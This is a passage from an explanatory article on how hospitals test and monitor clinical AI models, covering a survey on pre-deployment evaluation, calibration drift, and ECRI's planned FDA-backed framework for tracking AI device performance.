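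Nong's study found the same divide. Healthcare Dive reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to health systems. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not reflect the needs of local patients. These hospitals are therefore the most likely to need local calibration, but they are often the least able to do it.

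### Did hospitals adopt AI without testing it?

UPMC, a large Pittsburgh health system, reports in *Validation and Trust* (2026) that 92% of respondents to a survey said they evaluate AI tools from outside companies before using them. UPMC's Center for Connected Medicine ran the survey with KLAS Research, a health technology research firm. The figures in Yesil Science's *Hospitals Adopt AI Without Testing It First* (2026) match the survey's, but the survey doesn't support that headline.

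The headline seems to come from a different result, that only 44% have a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. Testing without one may be slow or superficial, and UPMC says methods ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots and other informal approaches. But a hospital can compute a conformal threshold in a spreadsheet if it can export the model's outputs and match them to confirmed diagnoses.

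The survey is also small, covering just over two dozen health system leaders. If there were 27 of them, 44% would be 12 people, and the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. UPMC also has an interest in the result, since the same announcement promotes Ahavi, its own platform for testing AI. The more useful finding may be that respondents had no strong consensus on how to measure success, which supports the worry that each hospital will set its own standard.

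### ECRI's plan to track devices in hospitals

A shared method for measuring performance could make hospitals' local results comparable. On November 18, 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient-safety group ECRI, said the nonprofit has an FDA contract to help develop a framework that would measure how AI devices perform over time where clinicians use them. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals.

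It is too early to say whether the framework will cover calibration. If hospitals report only accuracy, a drift in predicted risks like EuroSCORE's could go unnoticed. The framework would be more useful if hospitals also reported predicted and observed event rates, and coverage for any model that produces prediction sets.

ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and the first reports have arrived. Such reports can reveal a serious fault quickly, but they can't show whether coverage has fallen from 90% to 80%. Detecting that drop requires counting the cases the model got right as well as those it got wrong, and clinicians have little reason to report the cases it got right.

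Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before buying a device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. For a model with a local threshold, that means deciding who will check coverage, how large a drop is acceptable, and who can recalibrate the model or switch it off.
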